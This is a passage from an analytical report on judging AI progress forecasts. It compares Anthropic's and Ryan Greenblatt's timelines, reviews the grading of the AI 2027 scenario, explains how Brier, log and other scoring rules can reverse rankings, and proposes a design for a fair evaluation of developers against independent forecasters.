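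His main reason was METR's time horizon trend, which pointed to about 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. He thought Anthropic's forecast required AI to automate all research engineering by then. He also expected AI to do worse on a company's messy internal tasks than on METR's, and to take a long time to gain the last few missing skills. He didn't think partial automation would speed up progress enough either. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times as fast, AI progress might be only about 70% faster, because it also depends on other work and on computing power.

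Greenblatt took seriously the objection that AI had gone from almost useless to fairly good as an independent programmer in about 18 months, so another 18 months might be enough to make the remaining progress, regardless of the trend lines.

### What the result would show

An evaluator can compare the two forecasts with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. If powerful AI does not arrive in time, Greenblatt will have given that outcome 94% and Anthropic 50%:

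0.94 / 0.50 ≈ 1.9

The evidence would favour Greenblatt by about 1.9 to 1. If powerful AI does arrive, the ratio is:

0.50 / 0.06 ≈ 8.3

It would then favour Anthropic by about 8.3 to 1. The ratios differ because Greenblatt was much more confident, so being wrong would count against him more.

A reader might start out thinking that Anthropic and Greenblatt are equally likely to be the better forecaster. If powerful AI doesn't arrive, that reader should be about 65% confident that Greenblatt is better, and if it does, about 89% confident that Anthropic is. The first shift would be modest because Anthropic's forecast was 50%, so even if that probability was exactly right, there was an even chance that the result would favour Greenblatt.

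For this reason, one question isn't enough to rank the two sides. If the same probabilities applied to five questions and none of the events happened, the combined ratio would be about 23 to 1, which would be strong evidence if the questions were largely independent. Five forecasts that all depend on when AI can automate its own research would be close to a single test.

The ratios also depend on Greenblatt's assumption about the probability Anthropic meant by "could". At 25%, the evidence would favour Greenblatt by only 1.25 to 1 if the event didn't happen, and Anthropic by about 4.2 to 1 if it did.

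### Signs before the deadline

Greenblatt didn't want to wait until July 2027, so he worked out what progress should look like if powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027. He took the schedule of *AI 2027* and compressed it to about 60% of its length. Anthropic has not endorsed the result, but it shows what its forecast seems to require:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks AI usually completes |
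|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | About 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | All or nearly all |

Greenblatt himself expected that by December 2026 AI would provide a speed-up of about 1.75 times and complete tasks almost a day long, which is roughly what the schedule required in March.

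Progress was faster than he expected. By May, METR's time horizon at 80% success had already passed the three hours he had projected for the end of the year. In July, METR (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers from the growth in the code they produced. It calculated a speed-up of 2.75 to 2.91 times if all code is equally valuable, and 2.33 to 2.66 times if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Those figures are close to the June row and well above Greenblatt's forecast for December. METR warned that the true speed-up could be lower, because AI may write longer code to do the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

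The evidence on task length is less favourable to Anthropic. Greenblatt halves METR's time horizons to convert them to a company's internal tasks. Halving METR's standard June figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, gives under six hours, far short of two weeks. Even METR's calculation without the cheating attempts gives only about 36 hours. OpenAI's agents still often needed help with tasks of four to eight hours in the months before September, when the schedule required AI to complete tasks of many months. These figures are for OpenAI's models, though, and Anthropic may have had better ones in-house.

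The most recent evidence narrows the gap. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 70% faster, which is the speedup Greenblatt had expected if engineers worked ten times as fast. If both estimates are right, Anthropic was much closer to the compressed schedule than to Greenblatt's forecast. But the November estimate falls to about 30% if it uses METR's figure for all developers. AI could also speed up progress by helping with research ideas, in which case a 70% speedup would not require engineers to work ten times as fast.

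Greenblatt had written in advance that if progress fell between the two schedules, he would expect powerful AI sooner than before, and he thought Anthropic should expect it later.

### How both sides changed their forecasts

Greenblatt has revised his forecast in both directions. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that full automation of AI research within three years looked about half as likely as before. In spring 2026 he shortened his timelines, putting the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a later post in which he says he would "radically shorten" his timelines if Claude Mythos had really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive.

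Anthropic's leaders have become less definite. Semafor reported in January 2026 that Amodei thought powerful AI could be two years away, which would mean early 2028. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI had improved about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he might not have predicted how far it would go in coding. That margin is reasonable for a forecast of a long trend, but if a forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 allows for a two-year error, it can't be proved wrong before 2029.

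Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave probabilities in his personal newsletter in May 2026. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives about a 60% chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance for 2027. Clark did not expect it in 2026. Automating AI research is only one of the three abilities in Greenblatt's version of powerful AI, so if Clark accepted that version, he could hardly give powerful AI more than a 30% chance by mid-2027, let alone 50%. He hasn't said whether he still stands by Anthropic's original date.

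Clark's 60% and Greenblatt's 26% are the closest the two sides have come to answering the same question with a number. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028, the evidence will favour Clark by about 2.3 to 1. If not, the evidence will favour Greenblatt by about 1.9 to 1.

Part of their disagreement is about definitions. Clark asks whether a model could build its successor, however slowly. Greenblatt asks whether a company could dismiss all its human researchers and slow down by only about 5%, which is a much harder standard to meet. He gives a slightly higher probability, 30%, to an easier milestone, when a company would rather lose its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020.

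They also disagree about what AI research requires. Clark thinks the field advances mainly by making systems larger, finding what breaks and fixing it, so skilled AI engineers could do most of the work without brilliant ideas. He cites a test in which AI agents tried to improve small language models through further training. The best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by human experts. Greenblatt thinks much of AI research depends on judgment, where he sees slower progress, or on experiments that are expensive to check. Clark accepts that creativity may be an obstacle, so he gives 2027 only half the probability he gives the end of 2028.

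Clark says his reasoning comes mainly from public sources, including METR's time horizons, so if he turns out to be right, it won't show that inside information helped him. He also writes that missing the 2028 date would reveal a basic flaw in current methods.

### Other questions that both sides answered

No published study appears to compare developers' official forecasts with independent ones on a shared set of resolved questions.

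The LEAP panel comes closest to a direct comparison, because 20 employees of leading AI companies and 60 superforecasters answered the same questions, with the same wording and deadlines. Evaluators could compare the two groups' scores as the questions resolve, but the Forecasting Research Institute has not published separate accuracy figures for the company staff. With only 20 employees, a small difference could easily be due to chance, and their answers are personal opinions, not company forecasts. Even so, this comparison would be the best available evidence on whether working at a developer makes someone a better forecaster.

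Some questions have an independent forecast but no matching one from the developer. For example, FutureSearch gives a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report, before the end of 2027, that a model has crossed one of its two thresholds for automating or accelerating machine-learning research. The company's document for Gemini 4 Argon lists both thresholds as not reached, but this assesses one model and doesn't forecast later ones. If Google DeepMind published its own probability, evaluators could compare the two forecasts, though the company would also decide whether to report a crossing.

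### Company managers and financial analysts

Company earnings offer a better-tested comparison between insiders and outsiders. Managers of listed companies often forecast their annual earnings per share, and so do financial analysts outside the company. Both forecast the same number for the same year, and the company then reports the result. Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012) compared their accuracy in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*

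They found that analysts were more accurate when a company's earnings moved closely with economy-wide factors such as growth or energy costs. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on decisions that outsiders would struggle to predict, for example when the company had unusually large inventories, had spare capacity or was making a loss. A manager with a full warehouse knows whether the company plans to cut prices or production, while an analyst has to guess. The researchers found no sign that analysts knew more than managers about the industry as a whole, although analysts usually specialise by industry.

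If the same pattern holds for AI forecasts, developers should be better at predicting the release date and benchmark scores of their own next model. Independent groups should do better on outcomes that depend on the wider world, such as regulation, electricity supply or how fast other businesses adopt AI. This fits what is known about developers' inside information, but there are too few AI forecasts on record to confirm it.

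The analogy is weakest for the most important question, the overall pace of AI progress. A typical company has almost no influence on economic growth or energy prices, so its managers have no special knowledge of them. But a handful of developers account for most progress at the frontier of AI. Their private plans are part of the trend that outsiders try to forecast, so outsiders may lack the advantage that analysts have over managers.

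Earnings forecasts are also easier to score than AI forecasts. Companies report earnings under common accounting rules, and auditors check the annual accounts. Researchers can compare thousands of forecasts across many companies and years, so luck mostly averages out. For AI, they have only a few dozen claims from a few developers, often without probabilities or agreed definitions.

Managers and AI developers also have different incentives. Managers often benefit from forecasting earnings slightly low, because investors like a company that beats expectations. Developers that are raising money may benefit from forecasting high, and they receive the money long before anyone can check the forecast. A manager who exaggerates this year's earnings has to report the actual figure within months.

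## Whether the ranking changes with the accuracy measure

The ranking of two forecasters who answered the same questions can reverse when an evaluator switches accuracy measures. If such rank reversals are common, a table that ranks developers above or below independent groups may reflect the choice of measure more than the forecasters' skill.

### A reversal on ten questions

Suppose forecasters A and B answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. A gives the true answer a probability of 95% on nine of them and 1% on the tenth. B gives the true answer 65% every time.

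| Measure (lower is better) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.100 | 0.123 |
| Average log score | 0.507 | 0.431 |

A wins on the Brier score and B wins on the log score. Almost all of A's penalty comes from its one bad answer. The Brier penalty for a single answer can't exceed 1, so A's nine good answers are enough to make up for it. The log penalty for the same answer is 4.61, more than ten times B's log penalty on any question. B never makes a bad mistake but gets a moderate penalty on every question for being unsure, and that hedging counts for relatively more under the Brier score.

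A needs eight good answers for every mistake of this size to beat B on the Brier score, and 12 to beat B on the log score. The result also depends heavily on how bad the mistake was. If A had given the true answer a probability of 3% instead of 1%, A would have won on both measures. Few people could say whether they mean 1% or 3% when they call something "almost impossible".

### Thresholds, dominance and Murphy diagrams

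Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2016), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, trace such disagreements to the decisions that people base on forecasts. Suppose an official will prepare for a dangerous AI capability only if its probability is above some threshold. If preparing costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of harm, the sensible threshold is 10%. More generally, if the preventable harm counts as 1 and the threshold is t, the official loses t by preparing for an event that doesn't happen and 1 − t by failing to prepare for one that does. A correct decision has no loss.

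Every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of these losses over all possible thresholds, apart from a constant factor:

score = ∫ w(t) × (loss at threshold t) dt

The rules differ only in the weight w(t) they give each threshold t. The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2. The log score gives a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 101 at thresholds of 1% and 99%, roughly 25 times its weight of 4 at 50%.

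If all ten events in the example happened, the average losses at some thresholds are:

| Threshold | Loss from following A | Loss from following B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 97% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

An official who prepares whenever the forecast probability is at least 10% would prepare all ten times by following B, but would be unprepared once by following A. An investor who wants to be 80% sure before spending money would do better with A, because B's 65% forecasts would lead the investor to miss all ten opportunities.

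A Murphy diagram plots these losses for every threshold, with one curve per forecaster. If A's curve is never above B's and is below it at some thresholds, A dominates B and wins on every proper score that gives weight to those thresholds. In this example the curves cross at 65%, so some proper scores favour A and others favour B. People who have to prepare safeguards early care mostly about low thresholds, so B would serve them better, even if A had the lower Brier score.

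The choice of strictly proper score cannot change the ranking on a single yes-or-no question, because every such score improves as a forecast moves towards what happened. Jack Clark gave a 60% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, and Ryan Greenblatt gave 26%. If they can agree on what counts as fully automated, one of them will do better on every such score, and only the margin will depend on which score is used.

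Dominance also occurs in real data. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts gave a higher probability than superforecasters to each of the four AI outcomes that the Forecasting Research Institute reported. If all four are treated as events that happened, the experts have an average Brier score of 0.58, against 0.82 for the superforecasters, and an average log score of 1.55, against 2.60. No strictly proper score could put the superforecasters ahead. But anyone who had given all four outcomes even higher probabilities, for good reasons or bad, would have dominated the experts too.

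### When proper scores must agree

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, show that the better-informed of two forecasters does at least as well on average under every proper score if two conditions hold. One forecaster must know everything the other knows, and both must be calibrated in a demanding sense, so that their probabilities match the real chances given everything they know. The choice of proper score then cannot change their order on average, although luck can still change it on a short list of questions.

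Suppose half of a developer's training runs go well. A model from a good run has an 80% chance of passing some test, and a model from a bad run has a 20% chance. An outsider who can't see how the run went says 50%. An insider can see it, and may either report the true chances or exaggerate them:

| Forecaster | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider, always 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
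| Honest insider, 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Exaggerating insider, 99% or 1% | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The honest insider does better than the outsider on both measures. The exaggerating insider, who knows as much as the honest one, does better than the outsider on the Brier score but worse on the log score. If developers know more than outsiders but overstate what they know, an evaluator could rank either group first, depending on which measure they chose.

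*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2020) shows that the guarantee generally fails when forecasters use wrong models, estimate their models from limited data, or have different information. Patton illustrates this with survey forecasts of US inflation and recommends that survey organizers tell respondents exactly which measure will determine their score.

The ranking of two perfectly calibrated forecasters can depend on the accuracy measure just because they know different things. Suppose that half of a large set of events happen. An insider has seen the results for 14% of the questions, answers those with certainty and says 50% to the rest. An outsider has seen no results but follows trends well enough to say 70% or 30% to every question, and the events happen at those rates. The outsider has a slightly lower, and therefore better, expected Brier score (0.210 against 0.215),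 but the insider has the lower expected log score (0.596 against 0.611).

Developers and independent groups probably fail both conditions. Independent forecasters have repeatedly set their medians too low on benchmarks, and developers' boldest claims with specific dates have mostly been too high. Their knowledge overlaps, but each side knows things the other doesn't. Anthropic's staff can see unreleased Claude models but not OpenAI's unreleased models. They could read everything an outside forecaster reads, but public information helps only a forecaster who uses it. For example, when a company depends heavily on the wider economy, financial analysts forecast its earnings better than its managers do, even though the managers can read the same economic news.

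### Percentage points and log-odds

For forecasts of a number, the scale can matter as much as the rule. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified missed by 7.1 percentage points and the one for OSWorld missed by 12.6, so the OSWorld forecast looks much worse. But benchmark scores often follow an S-curve, rising quickly in the middle and slowly near the top, and a percentage point near the top then represents more progress. Log-odds allow for this:

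log-odds = ln(s / (1 − s))

Here s is the score as a fraction. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.50. On this scale the two misses are almost equal:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 0.55 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 0.57 |
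| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 20 | 1.03 |

The order of the four benchmarks stays the same, but one comparison with a baseline reverses. The starting score for SWE-bench Verified is disputed. If it was o3's 71.7%, a forecast of "no change" would have been 9.2 points too low, which is worse than the respondents' error of 7.1 points. In log-odds, "no change" does better, with an error of 0.51 against the respondents' 0.55. If the starting score was instead 62%, the best that the survey's judges accepted at the time, the log-odds error of "no change" rises to 0.95, and the respondents do better on both scales.

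Log-odds also require an assumption about the highest score a system can reach. Epoch AI reports that some respondents forecast about 90% because they expected SWE-bench Verified to level off there. If faulty tests make 5% of its problems unsolvable, and the evaluator excludes them, the miss grows from 0.55 to 0.78. If 10% are unsolvable, it grows to 1.60. The SWE-bench forecast would then be clearly worse than the OSWorld one, unless OSWorld has a similar ceiling.

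The choice of scale affects whether Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months was more accurate than a much lower one. If AI generated about 40% of all code by the deadline, as one estimate suggests, Amodei missed by 50 percentage points, and a forecast of 3% would have missed by only 37. In log-odds, Amodei missed by 2.6 and the 3% forecast would have missed by 3.1, so Amodei was closer. If the forecasts are judged only on code that reached production, and AI wrote 25% of it, the 3% forecast is closer on both scales. Log-odds suit a technology that spreads along an S-curve, but percentage points are better for a manager planning next year's hiring, who needs to know the actual share of work.

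Changing the scale can change which of two forecasts is closer only when the outcome lies between them. If both forecasts are too low, the higher one is closer on any scale that keeps numbers in order. On four of the survey's five benchmarks, including RE-Bench, the median forecast fell between the starting score and the outcome, so it was more accurate than a forecast of no change on every such scale. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was too high, so the ranking could depend on the scale.

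For time horizons, the range of outcomes in which the ranking depends on the scale can be narrow. The 197-day and 89-day trends from Claude Opus 4.5 gave forecasts of 11.3 and about 28 hours for late June 2026. The faster trend has the smaller error in hours if the true horizon was above 19.7 hours, and the smaller error in doublings if it was above 17.8 hours. The two scales give different rankings only between those figures. METR's standard interval for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 5 to 40 hours, so better measurement would do far more to settle the comparison than agreement on a scale.

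### The grading of *AI 2027*

Weights matter as soon as an evaluator combines different kinds of prediction into one grade. AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its *AI 2027* scenario early in 2026, and several choices gave noticeably different results:

| Choice | Pace of progress relative to the scenario |
|---|---|
| Average or median across categories | 58–66% |
| Mean of the 15 individual predictions | 75% |
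| Median of the 15 individual predictions | 84% |
| Time horizon only, against the graph first published | 66% |
| Time horizon only, against a corrected curve | 104% |

The group describes the seven predictions about compute as mostly on pace. If those seven had averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged 53%. Someone who wanted to know whether the scenario predicted the data-centre boom would reasonably give compute more weight than the group did.

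The choice affects the projected date of the scenario's takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence. In the scenario, the takeoff begins around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. If progress continued at 58% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would begin after 36 months, in spring 2028. At 84%, it would begin after 25 months, in spring 2027. The group used 65%, which gives late 2027, and then moved its estimate to mid-2028 because it expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

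The grade for an individual prediction also depends on which scores are used. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. AI Futures Project accepted Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the best actual score, a gain of 2.5 points out of a predicted 13, or 19% of the predicted pace. *Checking in on AI-2027* credits the same model with 80%, which would raise the pace to 62%. The higher score probably comes from a method that makes several attempts and picks one. The starting score of 72% may also come from multiple attempts, since it is close to the o3 score that the AI Digest judges rejected for being the best of five. With a starting score of 62% and a result of 74.5%, the pace would be 54%.

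The time horizon has two grades because the original graph contained a mistake. The curve that AI Futures Project published grew faster than the time horizon did in a typical run of its April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. METR's measurements were well behind the published curve, which gives the 66% grade, but slightly ahead of the model run, which gives the 104% grade. The 66% is the right grade for the forecast that readers saw, while the 104% is a better guide to whether the model behind it works. According to the group, a forecast from its newer model would have received a grade between the two.

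The grade for uplift is low for a different reason. The group lowered its estimate of where uplift started. In an invented example, the scenario predicted that uplift would rise from 1.3 to 1.6 times, but later evidence shows that it rose from 1.05 to 1.35. It grew by 0.3, as predicted. But an evaluator who measures from the original starting point of 1.3 finds a gain of only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted pace. A single pace figure can't show that the forecast was right about the growth but wrong about the level.

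Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) regraded the scenario in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and found that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of its pace. AI had probably caught up somewhat with the scenario, but the grading had also changed. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 compute predictions. They also left out the leading Chinese company's compute for lack of data and estimated uplift separately for public and internal models. Removing the bad benchmark grades would raise the average and removing the good compute grades would lower it, so readers can't treat the change from 65% to 70–90% as a measure of acceleration.

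The percentages also leave out predictions without numbers. AI Futures Project judged most of these on pace for 2025, but it put the leading US company's lead over its rivals at two months or less, compared with three to nine months in the scenario. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* rated the scenario's section on coding automation in early 2026 as very accurate. It counted the next section, in which China's government brings its AI companies together in mid-2026, as more of a miss because it found no sign of that happening.

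By November, the scenario appeared too slow by one measure and too fast by another. Lifland and colleagues estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam argues that the length of tasks AI can do with 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies. Both could be right, because AI can speed up research by doing many short tasks well. Naam's measure is closer to ordinary work, while the one Lifland and colleagues used is closer to what drives the scenario.

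The claim of a five-month lead rests on METR's heavily redacted report about Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also calls for much more concrete evidence. Tadepalli (2026), who largely endorsed METR's findings when they came out, names the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments as a likely driver of the acceleration in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. If he is right, AI contributed less to the acceleration and the five-month lead shrinks. He also objects that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and he points out that METR's evidence doesn't bear on whether automated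 research would lead to such AI.

### Three forecasts of one date

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also published ranges for the arrival of an automated coder, the coding milestone in their model:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
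| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

Suppose the automated coder arrives in January 2029. Three defensible measures then give three different orders (lower is better):

| Measure | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the median, in months | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Total pinball loss for the three dates, in months | 10.9 | 58.0 | 27.6 |
| The same loss, using the logarithm of months since August 2026 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

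Halstead has the best median because the invented outcome matches it. Kokotajlo has the worst median but wins easily when the evaluator scores all three dates in months, because his range is much narrower. Most of Lifland's loss comes from his 90% date, which is more than 41 years after the outcome. With logarithms, the difference between 2050 and 2070 hardly matters, so Halstead returns to first place and the other two are almost level. Under each measure, forecasters gain nothing by misreporting the dates it scores.

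The ranking can also change when an evaluator grades forecasts before the outcome is known, because the grades depend on what the evaluator expects at the time. In August, Lifland compared two older forecasts of when a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, would arrive. His own median was 2030 and his earlier model gave December 2028, and he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. Three months later, he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, a still more advanced system, in 2027. If they are right, the superhuman coder will arrive by then too, and December 2028 was the better forecast.

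### Real reversals and luck

Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule*, used forecasts of world events to test how much the choice of rule matters in practice. Researchers had often found that it made little difference, but they had usually compared only a few popular rules. Merkle and Steyvers compared a whole family of rules that weight thresholds by

w(t) = t^(α − 1) × (1 − t)^(β − 1)

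Setting α and β to 1 gives equal weights, as in the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. Unequal values put more weight on high or low thresholds, which suits someone for whom a false alarm is much worse than a missed event, or the reverse. The conclusions varied greatly across this family of rules, and the researchers advise choosing a rule that suits the forecasts' users. Their results are for world events, so they don't establish how often the ranking of AI forecasters changes with the scoring rule.

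Elon Musk's claim that superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure" could cause the log score and the Brier score to rank forecasters differently. If it doesn't arrive by then, he would have the worst possible log score regardless of his other forecasts, but if those were good enough, he could still rank ahead of more cautious people on the Brier score.

Two measures may also disagree by chance when the sample is too small to show which forecaster is better. In the example of A and B, B leads by 0.076 on the log score, but the standard error of that difference, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance, is about 0.46. A leads by 0.022 on the Brier score, with a standard error of about 0.10. Both leads are much smaller than their standard errors, so neither is evidence of skill. If the same pattern continued over 10,000 independent questions, the standard errors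 would shrink to 0.014 and 0.003, and the reversal would show that the two forecasters were good at different things.

Even when two measures give the same ranking, that ranking may be due to chance. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 had the better mean score on the benchmark questions and the better median (+0.088 against +0.023), according to Epoch AI. The difference in the means was well within the range of chance.

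Metaculus' 2023 record may contain another kind of reversal. The forecast that gave more weight to people with good records beat the ordinary crowd forecast on yes-or-no questions about AI but lost narrowly on questions about numbers and dates. The two results involve different questions as well as different measures, and the second gap is small, so luck could explain the reversal. Even so, an evaluator could make either method look better by publishing only one result.

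### Comparing developers with independent groups

How an evaluator interprets a developer's wording can matter more than the scoring rule. Suppose a developer writes "we expect" about ten events, seven of which happen, and an independent group gave each event a 55% chance.

| Forecast | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, if "we expect" means 60% | 0.220 | 0.632 |
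| Independent group, 55% | 0.233 | 0.658 |
| Developer, if "we expect" means 90% | 0.250 | 0.765 |

Under both rules, the developer ranks higher if the evaluator reads the phrase as 60% and lower if the evaluator reads it as 90%. A Murphy diagram can't settle the ranking, because the developer's curve also depends on how the evaluator reads the phrase.

The choice of questions can also matter more than the scoring rule. In the 2022 tournament, the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology, so an overall ranking of the two groups depends on how many questions the organisers included on each topic.

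The most stable results in this field are narrow, such as the experts' lead on the tournament's four AI outcomes and the AI Digest respondents' lead over a "no change" forecast on four benchmarks. Whether *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast, and by how much, still depends on which quantity is compared and how the quantities are weighted. Nobody can yet test whether changing the accuracy measure would change the ranking of developers against independent groups, because the two have too few resolved forecasts on shared questions and most of the developers' forecasts have no stated probability.

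## How to design an evaluation whose ranking can be trusted

The best templates for an evaluation of developers and independent groups are Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments and the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, two contests between AI systems and human forecasters. Their organisers have already dealt with many of the same methodological problems. But the contests cover general topics such as elections, petrol prices and share prices, so their results don't show who forecasts AI progress best.

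### Questions that neither side picks

The organiser should publish the questions and scoring rules before anyone makes a forecast. Metaculus explains in its tournament plan that once the results are known, someone can usually find a scoring method that supports the conclusion they prefer.

Both sides could propose questions, and the organiser could then draw from the pool at random. Metaculus did something similar in spring 2026, when its professional forecasters answered a random sample of the questions it gave to AI forecasting bots. For AI capabilities, the organiser should draw separately from questions about a developer's own next model, about the whole field, and about outside matters such as regulation. If the pattern in company earnings forecasts holds for AI, developers will do best on their own models and independent groups on outside matters. The overall ranking would then depend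 on the mix of questions, so the organiser should fix the mix in advance and also report results for each category.

Each quantity should be forecast for several deadlines, for example three months, one year and three years away. Knowledge of an unreleased model should help most over three months, but governments need the longer forecasts. Astral Codex Ten notes that forecasting research concentrates on short-term questions because nobody wants to wait decades for results. A forecaster who does well over three months may do badly over three years, so the organiser should report results separately for each time span.

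### Forecasts made on the same day

Both sides should forecast on the same day, because even a few days of news can improve a forecast. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post criticizing ForecastBench, compares that price with the one on the due date. Over 3,175 resolved questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077, about 9% lower. News about AI can matter more, as the o3 announcement did during the AI Digest survey.

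Neither side should see the other's forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute gave GPT-4.5 the market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says that nobody has checked whether today's leading systems forecast independently or just combine market prices. A developer could copy the Metaculus crowd, and an independent forecaster could move towards a date that a developer has announced. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots throughout the spring tournament.

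For numbers and dates, each forecaster should submit a full probability curve, or at least a fixed set of quantiles such as the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.

### An outside judge and one main score

A body that neither the developers nor the independent groups control should determine the outcome of each forecasting question. Where it can, it should run the benchmarks itself. Each question should state the benchmark version, the test software, the computing budget and how cheating will be handled. Sarma and colleagues want governments and philanthropic funders to pay for continuous testing that is independent of developers, including test sets that developers can't see.

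The judge also needs a rule for cancelling questions. Metaculus cancelled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring bot tournament. Cancelling a question can remove a bad forecast from someone's record, so whoever decides shouldn't know what anyone predicted.

The Brier score is a sensible main score for yes-or-no questions, and the CRPS is for numerical ones, with each numerical question's range rescaled from 0 to 1. The rescaled CRPS is an average of Brier scores, so the organiser can combine the two, but has to fix the ranges in advance.

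The log score should be one of the secondary measures, though forecasters can exploit it when predicting numbers. Metaculus found that when a quantity could only be a whole number, some bot makers submitted curves with a narrow spike at each whole number. This raised their scores without making their forecasts more accurate, and people who drew their curves on a screen couldn't add such spikes. The trick barely improves a forecaster's CRPS.

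A proper score can lose its advantages if the organiser transforms it. ForecastBench converts average Brier scores into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier). A reader pointed out that on a single question this amounts to absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed that the index isn't automatically proper, but said this doesn't affect the ranking. The index can also change even if the forecasts stay the same, because ForecastBench rescales it as its pool of questions changes. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months for this reason, although they had made their forecasts in 2024. Organisers should therefore always publish the untransformed scores.

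### Forecasters who skip questions

According to *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), a paper on comparing systems that took different tests, plain averages are fair only if every system answers every question or the missing answers are unrelated to difficulty. The simplest remedy is to compare two forecasters only on questions that both answered. In Metaculus's 2024 tournament, one bot ranked 40th among the bots but first in direct comparisons with the professionals. It had given a 1% chance to a music award result that then happened, but the professionals hadn't forecast that question, so it didn't affect the direct comparisons. Metaculus attributed most of the difference between the two rankings to noise.

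If two forecasters have few questions in common, the evaluator has to estimate how hard each question was. On questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. On questions from data series, it uses a two-way fixed effects model, which in its basic form is:

Brier score of forecaster i on question j = aᵢ + dⱼ + random error

Here aᵢ is the forecaster's general level of error and dⱼ is the question's difficulty. The evaluator finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Suppose a developer answers only easy questions and averages 0.10, while an independent group answers only hard ones and averages 0.20. A trend baseline answers both kinds and averages 0.12 on the easy questions and 0.26 on the hard ones. The developer beat the baseline by 0.02 and the group beat it by 0.06, so the group ranks first after adjustment, although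 its raw score is twice as bad as the developer's.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's simulations, which Dominus summarises, the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for a ranking by plain Brier scores. But the method assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score rises by 0.10 from one question to another, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.07. Forecasters who get harder questions therefore look better relative to the market than they should. Dominus estimates that this hardly affected the superforecasters' score.

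The adjustment also needs forecasters who link the two sides by answering some of the same questions as each. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so ForecastBench could compare them only through other models.

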